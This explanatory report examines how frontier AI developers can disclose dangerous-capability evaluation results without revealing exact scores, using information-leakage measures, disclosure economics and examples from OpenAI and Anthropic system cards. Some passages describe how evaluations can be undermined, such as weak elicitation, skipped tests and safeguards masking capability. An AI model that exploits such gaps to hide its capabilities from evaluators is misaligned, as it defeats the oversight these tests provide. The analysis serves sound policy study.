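# Disclosing AI risk findings without revealing exact capabilities: thresholds, confidential filing and cryptographic proof

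## What a published risk finding tells the public, regulators and rivals

Developers of the most advanced AI systems, called frontier models, run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something seriously harmful, such as help make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. They need these tests because they do not choose a model's skills one by one. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early paper arguing for such testing, warned that a developer could unintentionally train a model skilled in deception, hacking or weapons design. A risk finding is the developer's conclusion about how dangerous a model is or could be, together with the evidence for it. Several leading developers publish some version of their risk findings in a document called a model report or system card.

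A detailed report of a risk finding lets outsiders check the developer's claim, but competitors and would-be attackers can read it too. A bare assurance that the model is safe gives competitors and attackers little to use, but everyone else has to take the developer's word. The problem is worst for models that nobody outside the company can use, because outsiders can't compare the model's behaviour with the claims, as they could with a public model. They have only what the company chooses to report. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported alarm inside two of the leading developers, drawing on more than two dozen sources.

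### What a full report contains

Evaluations take several forms. A benchmark is a fixed, scored set of questions or tasks. In red-teaming, testers try to draw harmful output from the model. A human uplift study compares people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. Developers and regulators often compare the results with a capability threshold, a level set in advance at which they require stronger safeguards.

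*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its illustrative texts show how much the meaning of a score depends on the information reported with it. The example begins with a threat model, which describes who might do harm and how. Here, a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 tries to synthesise one of the most dangerous pathogens on the US control list. Laboratory technique is a major barrier for such a group, so the model is tested on troubleshooting virology experiments. Human novices score 60%. Before the test, the developer registers with an outside party that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting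 skill. A higher score would be only minor evidence that it has that skill, and would call for more testing.

A reader also needs to know how much elicitation the testers did, meaning how hard they tried to bring out the most the model can do. They may refine the prompts, give the model tools or train it further. A low score can result from a weak model, too little elicitation, or safeguards that made the model refuse. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) gives an example from an earlier generation of models. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both reached 70 to 75% accuracy on hazardous chemistry, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of dangerous requests and o1 with only 10 to 15%. Someone who saw only the compliance rates would think o1 was much less capable, when in fact it refused more often. An attacker who got around the safeguards would have much the same knowledge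 to draw on in either model.

Finally, McCaslin and colleagues want developers to explain their reasoning by stating their overall conclusion, what result would have overturned it, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed. They note that their standard covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a well-documented report can describe a bad evaluation. This caveat matters because the tests are immature. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, says that translating benchmark results into a level of risk is challenging. A finding that a model is "below the threshold" describes only its result on one test under one set of conditions.

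### Four readers

Members of the public such as journalists, academics and independent specialists use the details of a published finding mainly to look for mistakes. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* describes how an outside analyst reviewed OpenAI's biological tests of its o1-preview model. The analyst praised the company for publishing the tests, but concluded that they did not show whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of "high risk", and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. Nobody could have made that criticism if OpenAI had published only a one-line verdict. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues more broadly that public disclosure lets government, the press, civil society and researchers hold a company to account together.

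Governments need to know when to intervene, preferably before a dangerous model exists. *The Closing Window* therefore recommends mandatory reporting of capabilities, with particular attention to the automation of AI research. The trend across models can matter more to governments than the verdict on any single model, because a new safeguard or biosecurity programme takes time to build.

Rival developers learn how capable a competitor's models are and, if the report is detailed, how the competitor achieved this. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but judged that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this drawback. According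 to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, developers typically guard such data closely. Rivals can also put disclosures to good use, for example by copying a better test.

Would-be attackers want to know which model to use and how to get harmful help from it. The main industry guidance on handling this risk is the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), a brief from an association of frontier developers. It lets anyone see high-level methods and key findings, limits fully specified threat models to trusted experts, and reserves specific vulnerabilities for the few parties who can act on them. The brief also warns of attention hazards, where a report gives no instructions for causing harm but alerts people to a possibility they had overlooked. Elicitation methods are harder to handle because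 an auditor must know them to judge a low score. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper on cooperation between government AI safety institutes, points out that these methods could also help someone misuse existing or future models.

### Three reasons for secrecy

Anthropic has promised to publish key information about its evaluations, "not including sensitive details" (quoted in McCaslin et al.). "Sensitive" can mean at least three things, and the case for withholding information differs for each.

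One kind of information a company may want to withhold is the trade secret. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives examples such as how a company divides its computing power, or where in its training process it uses its own models. The company loses if competitors learn these things, but that is a poor reason for keeping them from a regulator or an auditor under a duty of confidence. In practice, trade secrets are hard to separate from facts needed to judge risk. In October 2026, Reuters reported disputes over outside evaluators' reports in which supposed intellectual property overlapped with such facts.

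Information useful for causing harm is different because disclosing it can hurt third parties. A company would have reason to withhold a working method for extracting pathogen protocols even if it had no competitors. The remedy is to share the method only with people who need it, and sometimes to delay wider sharing. The Frontier Model Forum suggests waiting until the developer has fixed the vulnerability or until a set period, such as 12 months, has passed.

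The remaining reason for secrecy is to avoid spurring rivals, who may react to the mere fact that a company has made a leap. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a developer visibly shifts computing power towards internal use, competitors may feel compelled to speed up their own research. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some behavioural support. Its participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development in a race of at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of the game ending after each further round, and falling behind led them to make unsafe choices. A laboratory game is weak evidence about companies with boards and investors, but it does suggest that news of a rival's lead makes developers less cautious. Redacting the methods doesn't prevent this, because the score alone reveals the lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple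 Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues, however, that racing itself promotes secrecy, which makes it harder to debate the risks in public.

### Leakage and accountability

Leakage is what a reader can infer about the exact result from the message, its timing or its absence, and information theory offers ways to measure it. The Frontier Model Forum's brief notes that researchers who find that a model has crossed a threshold may keep most of the potentially harmful detail private and publish only an overall risk level. It adds that some experts think a developer who claims a model *lacks* a capability should disclose more than usual. If developers follow both practices, a report with little detail suggests a worrying result, regardless of its wording.

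Accountability, the thing that secrecy puts at risk, consists of three abilities on the part of outsiders.

- **Catching a false claim.** McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions data for its diesel cars.
- **Judging whether the test and the threshold were sound.** An honest result from a bad test misleads as well as a lie does. The analyst of o1-preview had enough detail to make this judgement. Outsiders have far less to go on with the US government's framework for deciding which frontier models companies can release, since, as Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, complained, almost nobody knows its contents.
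- **Acting on the finding in time.** Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before it published safety results, and in the interval, as Transformer observed, outsiders did not know whether the company had tested the model for safety at all.

A disclosure can satisfy one of these and fail the others. A true statement about a sound test is of little use to a health ministry if it arrives a year late.

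In a hypothetical case, a developer called Larkfield tests a new model on 200 laboratory troubleshooting questions. Its bioweapons threshold is 60%, or 120 correct answers. The model gets 116 right (58%), up from its predecessor's 44% six months earlier. If the questions are independent, the standard error of the new score is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 200), about 3.5 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 51% to 65%. The score is below the threshold, but the interval includes 60%, so the model's underlying ability could be at or above it.

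If Larkfield publishes all of this, the public sees how thin the margin is and can ask why the safeguards for the next level are not already in place. A government can see that another gain of the same size would put the next model well over the threshold. Rivals learn that a jump of 14 points in half a year is possible. An attacker learns which model to target, and that slightly better elicitation might be enough. But the 58% figure reveals no trade secret or method, so Larkfield's only good reasons to withhold it are the race between developers and the attention it would attract.

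Suppose instead that Larkfield announces only that the model fell below its threshold. This reveals much less, but it would also have been true if the result had been 20%. Readers don't learn the margin or the trend, the two facts that would have shown them the matter was urgent.

### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) offers terms for discussing the general problem that Larkfield faces. It uses "structured transparency" to mean arrangements that allow a desired use of information without allowing its misuse. Its example is a bomb-sniffing dog, whose handler learns that a bag is safe but nothing else about its contents.

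Three obstacles make such arrangements rare. First, whoever receives information can copy it and use it as they like. Second, information often comes bundled with other information, so a driver who wants to prove her age must show a licence that also has her address on it. Similarly, full transcripts of a test would help an outsider verify the score, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) cautions that they might also reveal hazardous information. A trusted overseer can avoid both problems by reading everything and reporting only the conclusion, but the third obstacle is that someone else must then supervise the overseer.

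Trask and colleagues divide the task into five parts and use a posted letter as an example of each. The right-hand column applies each part to Larkfield. Larkfield's model consists of weights, which are the numbers that training produces.

| Part | The letter | Larkfield's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | An envelope stops the carrier from reading it | An evaluator runs the test without seeing the weights, and Larkfield does not see the questions |
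| Output privacy | The writer leaves private matters out of the text | Readers of the result cannot work back to facts that Larkfield withheld |
| Input verification | A signature shows who sent it | Readers can confirm which model and which questions went into the test |
| Output verification | A wax seal shows that nobody altered it | Readers can confirm that the published result came from that test |
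| Flow governance | Only the recipient can open the safe that holds it | No party can change the rules on who learns what without the others' consent |

The first two rows are easy to confuse, but the difference is decisive for risk findings. Weights and test questions are inputs, while the score is an output. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) applies the same five parts to outside testing of AI models and lists tools for each, including encrypted computation and sealed hardware for input privacy. Even if Larkfield used the best of these tools, so that no outsider saw the weights and no employee saw the questions, the system would still output the 58% score. Tlaie and Farrell also warn that people can reverse-engineer results even when the inputs stay hidden.

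Larkfield can hide its score by publishing only "below the threshold", but this does not protect its weights from the evaluator who ran the test. Differential privacy, the standard mathematical tool for output privacy, does not fit this case neatly either. It adds random noise to a statistic so that readers can learn the overall figure without learning about any one record in the data, whereas Larkfield wants to keep the overall figure secret.

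But *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023), which applies the framework to AI governance, observes that privacy for inputs and outputs can conflict with a recipient's need to verify what they receive. The less Larkfield publishes, the more its readers depend on proof that it tested the right model with the right questions and reported the outcome honestly. Even complete proof of that would not show whether 60% was a sensible threshold. Trask and colleagues address only how to enforce an information flow, and leave its designers to decide who ought to know what.

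## How to measure what a partial statement gives away

Larkfield could publish its model's exact score, a band that contains the score, or only a verdict. To choose, it has to know how much a rival would learn from each. Computer scientists face the same question about programs that handle secrets. For example, a login page that rejects a wrong password reveals a little about the right one. The field of quantitative information flow measures how much such programs reveal.

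*Information Leakage Games* (2017) sets out the field's standard framework. A secret has several possible values, and a reader starts with a probability for each. A rule turns the secret into a message. The reader, who knows the rule, uses the message to revise the probabilities. Leakage is how much more useful the reader's knowledge is after the message than before it.

For a risk finding, the secret is the exact result, and the rule is what the developer does with it, such as publishing "above" if the result reaches a threshold and "below" if it does not. Suppose Larkfield's rival divides the possible results into 64 levels, with 64 the most dangerous, and at first considers them equally likely.

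### Bits

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in the 1940s, measured uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities, and each further bit doubles the number of possibilities, so 64 equally likely levels amount to 6 bits. If X is the secret and p(x) is the probability of each value, the general formula for the uncertainty, or entropy, is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

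A message that leaves n of the 64 levels possible gives the rival log₂(64/n) bits. If Larkfield's threshold is at the midpoint, either verdict leaves 32 levels and reveals 1 bit. If Larkfield announces which of four equal bands contains the result, 16 levels remain and the rival gains 2 bits.

A high threshold is less even. If it marks off the top eighth of the scale, levels 57 to 64, then "below" leaves 56 levels and reveals only 0.19 bits, while "above" leaves eight and reveals 3 bits. The rival expects "below" seven times in eight, so the average is 7/8 × 0.19 + 1/8 × 3, or 0.54 bits. Information theorists call this average the mutual information between the secret and the message Y:

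I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

where H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the reader has seen the message. On this measure the high threshold is the more discreet choice. But the average is low only because the revealing message is rare, and a developer whose model has just crossed the threshold has to send that message.

### Guesses

The computer scientist Geoffrey Smith objected to measuring leaks in this way in 2009. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) summarises his point: an average number of bits suits an engineer who will use a communication line many times, but not the owner of a secret whose adversary sees one output or a handful. Smith proposed to ask instead how likely the adversary is to guess the secret in a single try. He called this probability the vulnerability of the secret. Before any message it is the probability of the likeliest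 value, and afterwards it is the same thing averaged over the possible messages:

V(X) = max p(x)

V(X | Y) = Σ p(y) max p(x | y)

The min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of their ratio, log₂[V(X | Y) / V(X)]. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) also gives a version that uses the difference, V(X | Y) − V(X), which shows how much the chance of a correct guess has risen in absolute terms. A rival whose chance of naming Larkfield's exact level doubles from 1 in 64 to 1 in 32 has gained 1 bit, but will still be wrong about 97% of the time.

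| What Larkfield publishes | Shannon leakage (average bits) | Min-entropy leakage (bits) | Rival's chance of naming the exact level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, threshold at the midpoint | 1 | 1 | 1 in 32 |
| Verdict, threshold at the top eighth | 0.54 | 1 | 1 in 32 |
| One of four equal bands | 2 | 2 | 1 in 16 |
| Exact level | 6 | 6 | Certain |

The measures differ only over the high threshold, because they average and take logarithms in opposite orders. "Below" multiplies the rival's chance of a correct guess by 8/7, and "above" multiplies it by 8. Min-entropy leakage averages these factors (7/8 × 8/7 + 1/8 × 8 = 2) and then takes the logarithm, giving 1 bit. Shannon's measure takes the logarithms first, which reduces the factor of 8 to 3, and then averages. A rare but very revealing message therefore counts for much less in Shannon's measure.

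The gap can be much larger with a longer secret. Lecture slides by Bultan (2021), *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels*, work through Smith's example of two programs, using a 16-bit secret. The first program prints the whole secret one time in eight and otherwise prints something uninformative. The second always prints the last three bits. By Shannon's measure the first program is safer, leaking about 2.2 bits against the second's 3, but its min-entropy leakage is 13 bits against 3.

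Bultan presents min-entropy as a way to examine the worst case, but min-entropy also averages over the messages. Larkfield cannot tell from either figure in the table's second row that "above" would give away 3 bits. A developer that expects to announce one verdict on one flagship model should look at each possible message separately.

### What the rival already believes, and what it wants to know

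Both measures depend on what the reader already believes. *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) makes this point in reply to Smith. If the reader already knows that the secret is not one that the first program prints in full, that program reveals nothing and the second leaks more. Similarly, a rival who is certain that Larkfield's model falls short of the top eighth learns nothing from "below", but would still learn almost a full bit from being told whether the model is above or below the midpoint.

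Developers seldom know what their rivals believe, so it helps to have a limit that holds for any beliefs. For a rule with no randomness, that limit is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different messages it can produce. A verdict can therefore leak at most 1 bit on either measure, and a report using four bands at most 2 bits, wherever the boundaries lie. The limit applies to the average, so a single message can give away more.

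A rival may not care about the exact level. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) describes g-leakage, a generalisation of min-entropy leakage in which a "gain function" scores each guess by what it is worth to the guesser. Min-entropy leakage is the special case in which only an exact guess is worth anything.

Suppose a rival wants to know only whether Larkfield's model is in the top eighth, because it would speed up its own work if so. With no information, it guesses "no" and is right seven times in eight. A midpoint verdict doesn't improve those odds, because even after "above", three-quarters of the remaining levels are short of the top eighth, so the rival still guesses "no". For this rival the midpoint verdict leaks nothing, although both of the other measures put it at 1 bit. A verdict at the high threshold, which seemed to leak little on Shannon's measure,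 answers the rival's question completely.

The limit set by counting messages also holds under this new measure. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* cites a result, nicknamed the "miracle" theorem, that establishes this for every gain function.

### Several statements about the same model

Several statements about the same model can together reveal more than any one of them. Six yes-or-no verdicts have at most 2⁶ = 64 combinations, which is just enough to distinguish 64 capability levels if the thresholds are well placed.

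If Larkfield's model is at level 45, six successive verdicts could place it at 33 or above, below 49, at 41 or above, at 45 or above, below 47 and below 46. Each verdict gives away 1 bit and sounds vague by itself, but together they give the rival the exact level.

This works only because someone chose each threshold based on the previous answer. Six thresholds fixed in advance divide the scale into at most seven bands, which caps the average leak at log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. A developer that answers one-off questions from journalists, customers and several governments therefore risks revealing more than one that publishes verdicts on a fixed list of thresholds.

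Rerunning a test and publishing each verdict reveals more about a model's ability, whereas repeating the verdict on a single result does not. If Larkfield's 58% were the model's true ability and the company ran its 200-question test repeatedly with fresh questions, the model would reach the 60% threshold by chance about three times in ten. A model with a true ability of 44% would almost never reach it. A rival who saw three passes in ten runs could therefore infer from the verdicts alone that the model was close to the threshold.

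### What silence reveals

All these figures assume that Larkfield follows a rule set before it sees the result. If it can choose what to publish after seeing the result, its choice is also evidence, even if it publishes nothing.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If he says nothing, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have promised "at least three". Similarly, the buyer should take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised "at least seven". The seller gains nothing by being vague, so he discloses everything, a result economists call unravelling.

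The argument rests on five premises, which for an AI developer would be these:

1. The developer has a result, and its readers know that it has one.
2. It can publish the result and prove it at no cost.
3. It can be vague but cannot lie.
4. It wants to push every reader's beliefs in the same direction, and the readers know which.
5. The readers think through what its choice implies.

Suppose all five hold and Larkfield cares only about looking harmless to a regulator. At level 1 it would publish. Silence would then mean level 2 or higher, so at level 2 it would also do better to publish. The same reasoning applies at every level up to 63. Only at level 64 would Larkfield have nothing to gain by publishing, so the regulator can take silence to mean level 64.

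Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who reports selectively to a buyer. He noted that when a product is said to "meet or exceed" a standard, the buyer may infer that it does not exceed it by much. A sceptical regulator would likewise read "below level 57" as level 56. The statement gives away 0.19 bits if a fixed rule produced it, and all 6 bits if Larkfield chose the wording after seeing the result.

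Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the available data. In that case the salesman reports the most favourable items, and the buyer should assume that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown. This is a reasonable way to read a system card that presents five reassuring evaluations when the developer probably ran more.

Grossman also concluded that where unravelling works, a law that compels disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying. His argument covers only claims that a third party can check cheaply. He gives the example of a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world, a claim too vague for anyone to verify. The claim "our model is safe" is also too vague to verify.

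### What stops the unravelling

The first premise is the weakest in AI. Milgrom acknowledged that his buyer must be able to detect when the salesman is withholding something. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) examined why managers withhold forecasts whose release would move the share price without changing the company's earnings. The explanation later economists build on is that investors do not know whether the manager has a forecast.

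*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a similar case in which tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, so the buyer cannot tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one.

We can use the 64 levels to measure how much a developer could hide in this way. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that Larkfield has tested its model, and Larkfield has no way to prove that it has not. If Larkfield publishes nothing, the regulator has to average over an untested model, which could be at any level, and a tested model with a bad result. That average is about level 38, so Larkfield publishes any result up to 37 and conceals the rest. If the regulator is 90% sure that a test took place, Larkfield publishes any result up to level 49 and conceals only the 15 most dangerous levels.

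A later paper by Dye, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, finds the same pattern in financial markets, where companies withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the companies have anything to withhold. A public record that a test took place would therefore make a developer's silence much more informative, even if the record contained no results. The developer could still avoid that inference by not testing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists skipping relevant tests and putting little effort into elicitation among the ways a company could undermine dangerous-capability evaluations.

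Unravelling also stops early if disclosure is costly. Suppose publishing would help Larkfield's rivals so much that Larkfield would accept looking four levels more dangerous than it is to avoid publishing. It then conceals the top eight levels, and if the cost doubles it conceals the top 16. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) attributes the general result to Robert Verrecchia, who showed in 1983 that a higher fixed cost means a company's news must be better before it will publish. Verrecchia later found that precise information is harder to withhold, because readers punish silence more when the information is precise. Zhu points out in lecture slides on the 1983 paper that the cost may fall as information ages, which could explain why companies publish late.

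Commercial damage is only one deterrent to disclosure. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) described several others that discouraged reports to the US government at the time. Confirming a dangerous capability could be a crime, for example if the tester had to make a controlled substance to do it. Employees and contractors who had signed non-disclosure agreements had no whistleblower protection, and no government office was clearly responsible for receiving voluntary reports.

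The fifth premise fails if readers have never thought of the danger. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, found that a monopolist is less likely to disclose that its product is harmful when a larger share of customers are unaware that it might be. Customers who haven't thought of the risk draw no conclusion from the monopolist's silence.

### Rules fixed in advance

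A developer can also prevent unravelling openly, by binding itself to a rule before it knows the result. If Larkfield has committed, or is required by law, to publish only "above" or "below" level 57, readers can't infer anything from its failure to boast of level 10, because it was not free to do so. The modest figures for a verdict apply only under such a rule.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) began a line of research on rules of this kind. Hedlund describes earlier work as mostly studying senders who already held private information. Kamenica and Gentzkow asked what information a sender would choose to generate if it initially knew no more than the receiver and committed to revealing everything it found.

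Such a sender can still influence the outcome through its choice of rule. A regulator might allow a release only if the chance that the model is in the top eighth is 10% or less. With no information the chance is 12.5%, so the regulator blocks the model. A threshold at level 57 would allow release at 56 of the 64 levels. If Larkfield can move the threshold up to level 63, a report of "below" leaves 62 possible levels, six of them in the top eighth. The chance is then 9.7%, so the regulator allows the release. Larkfield can now release the model at 62 of the 64 levels without making a false statement. Binding rules protect the exact result, but they make the choice of who sets the threshold much more important.

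### Investors and regulators

A commercial developer doesn't fit the fourth premise, because investors want a capable model, regulators worry about one, and both read the same announcement. If both apply Grossman's logic, investors will take silence as a sign that the model is weak and regulators will take it as a sign that the model is dangerous, and at most one of those inferences is right.

If Larkfield cares more about its investors, it behaves like the apple seller and publishes high results, so silence suggests weakness. If it cares more about the regulator, silence suggests danger. If it cares about both equally, any statement that raises its standing with one lowers it by the same amount with the other. Larkfield then has no reason to publish at any level, and its silence is uninformative. Outsiders who don't know how the company weighs its audiences can therefore infer little from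 a missing result.

In practice, regulators may ignore everything below a threshold and act firmly above it, rather than respond gradually. A developer just below the threshold then has good reason to publish, because it will impress investors without prompting regulators to act, but once it crosses the threshold it has reason to stay silent.

Economists have studied several versions of this problem. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) looked at statements that nobody can verify and found that a second audience may either keep the speaker honest with the first or ruin communication with it. *Lobbying with two audiences* considers statements that the speaker can prove. It finds that a speaker who would reveal everything to each audience in private may not do so in public, but a speaker who would reveal everything in public would also do so in private.

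Larkfield is an example of this when its audiences are equally important. If it could speak to the regulator alone, the regulator would take silence to mean level 64, and Larkfield would have to disclose. In *Simultaneous Signaling to the Capital and Product Markets*, Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1987) studied a company whose dealings with investors are visible to a competitor. They found that the reasonable outcome is often "pooling", in which strong and weak companies behave alike, so outsiders cannot tell them apart.

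### What rivals can work out for themselves

Rivals rarely consider all 64 levels equally likely. A released model's price gives a rough idea of its running cost, and so of its size. The release date shows how long the developer has had since its last model. Anyone can run public benchmarks on the model, and one that does well on general biology questions will probably do well on hazardous ones too.

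Suppose these clues convince Larkfield's rival that the model is somewhere between levels 53 and 60. The rival's uncertainty has fallen from 6 bits to 3 before Larkfield has published anything. A verdict at the midpoint would now give it no new information, but a verdict at the top eighth has become more informative because that threshold splits the remaining range in half. A verdict of "below" would leave the rival with four possible levels, compared with 56 for a reader who had no clues. Larkfield therefore can't tell from the wording alone how much its statement will leak, and the best-informed rivals, who are probably also its closest competitors, may learn the most from it.

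A rival's clues can also be wrong. Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone, in *Quantifying Leakage in the Presence of Unreliable Sources of Information*, extended min-entropy leakage to attackers whose side information may be inaccurate or out of date. A rival who wrongly inferred from a low price that the model is weak would learn more from a verdict of "above" than the averages suggest, because the verdict would also correct that mistake.

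Public clues also affect what developers choose to publish. In *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023) model company managers and investors and find that more public information can lead to more voluntary disclosure, contrary to the common intuition that it makes disclosure unnecessary. When a developer uses an AI model only internally, outsiders have no price, release date or benchmark scores to go on, and may not even know there is anything to disclose.

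## Pass/fail statements against a capability threshold

The simplest way to report a risk finding without the score is to state which side of a capability threshold the model falls on. This reveals very little if the developer fixed the rule for deciding it in advance. The rule rarely just compares one score with one number, because the thresholds describe real-world harm, which no test measures directly.

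### From definition to verdict

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for capabilities that could cause severe harm. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI cannot test this by letting a model attack real companies, so it uses substitute tests.

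OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the procedure for a coding model that the company released in February 2026:

1. Staff studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm. Every one had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to do damage at scale or avoid discovery.
2. They chose a test for each skill. Capture-the-flag challenges are hacking puzzles with a hidden string to retrieve. CVE-Bench measures how consistently a model can exploit real flaws in web applications. Cyber Range asks it to carry out a complete attack on an imitation network.
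3. They set a "canary threshold" for each test, a score meant to give early warning.
4. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, and its leadership weigh the results with other evidence and decide.

OpenAI treats passing all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, because the tests are easier than real attacks. The puzzles follow scripted paths, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and Cyber Range lacks the defences and monitoring of a hardened target. A model should therefore pass the tests some time before it becomes dangerous, which creates a safety margin. OpenAI widens this margin in biology by counting a refusal to answer as a success. On one biology test, GPT-5.2-Thinking either refused to answer or gave only a deliberately safe answer on 30% of the questions.

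Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and sets alert thresholds below them, so that a model should reach the alert threshold first. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for one cybersecurity level but not the level itself. Readers could infer that the model was close to that level, which they could not have learned from "not reached" alone.

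The developer makes the final decision. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of an Anthropic release, Zvi writes that one team at Anthropic evaluates the model, another criticises the findings, the Responsible Scaling Officer receives them, and the chief executive decides. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its Safety Advisory Group may review the company's determinations and a board committee may oversee them.

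### Four verdicts that readers confuse

| Wording | What the developer claims | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Not reached | The evidence as a whole puts the model below the threshold | How far below, and how hard the testers tried |
| Cannot be ruled out | The evidence no longer shows that the model is below | Whether it is above |
| Treated as reached, as a precaution | The developer has applied the safeguards for that threshold | Whether the model needs them |
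| Reached | The evidence shows that the model has the capability | How far above it is |

"Cannot be ruled out" describes the evidence about a threshold, and developers often respond to that evidence by treating the threshold as reached. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 explained that the company could not rule out that the model gave significant help with weapons, so it applied the stricter safeguards known as ASL-3. OpenAI likewise said that it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex was High in cybersecurity, but would treat it as High because it could not rule this out.

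Even the developer's chief executive can blur the distinction. Fortune (2026) quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI describing GPT-5.3-Codex as "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Anyone who read only his post would have thought OpenAI had established the capability.

"Not reached" also covers claims of different strength. OpenAI said it could rule out a High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex in AI self-improvement, where High means matching a capable mid-career research engineer. On cybersecurity, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the company saw "no indication" that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities. This claim is weaker, and how reassuring it is depends on how thoroughly Anthropic looked for such indications.

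The meaning of a pass/fail statement can depend on its verb, as in Anthropic's statements about chemical and biological weapons. Under Anthropic's thresholds, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic "judged" that the model had CB-1 capabilities. Three weeks later, it said it "treats" Opus 5.5 as having them. Anthropic found only modest differences between the two models, so it may have meant the same thing both times. But someone who read only the Opus 5.5 summary could not tell whether Anthropic had established the capability or was being cautious.

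A high score on a weak test can lead to a precautionary rating at one company and no verdict at another. On a test of running covert influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its manipulation thresholds. Anthropic called the result "inconclusive" because the test appeared too easy for current models and used simulated targets instead of people. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.3-Codex were also imperfect, but OpenAI decided to treat the model as High.

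### What changes while the verdict stays the same

Before GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said that GPT-5-Codex was stronger in cybersecurity than its predecessors but did not reach High. It gave the same verdict on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex. The verdicts alone showed no change, although scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*.

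OpenAI partly made up for this by saying in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max system card that it expected models to cross the High threshold "in the near future". Rivals could learn from this forecast that the company was close, but people who defend computer systems also got more than two months' warning before the rating changed.

Conversely, a new verdict does not necessarily mean a sudden leap in capability. OpenAI had judged that GPT-5.2-Codex was not consistent enough to be High, and its successor was the first model to pass all three canary thresholds. Yet the two did equally well on capture-the-flag challenges, and their other results, some of which came from Irregular, an outside security laboratory, were mixed.

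| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range scenarios solved | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Irregular: attacks on simulated networks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 52% | 53% |
| OpenAI's verdict on High | Not reached | Treated as reached |

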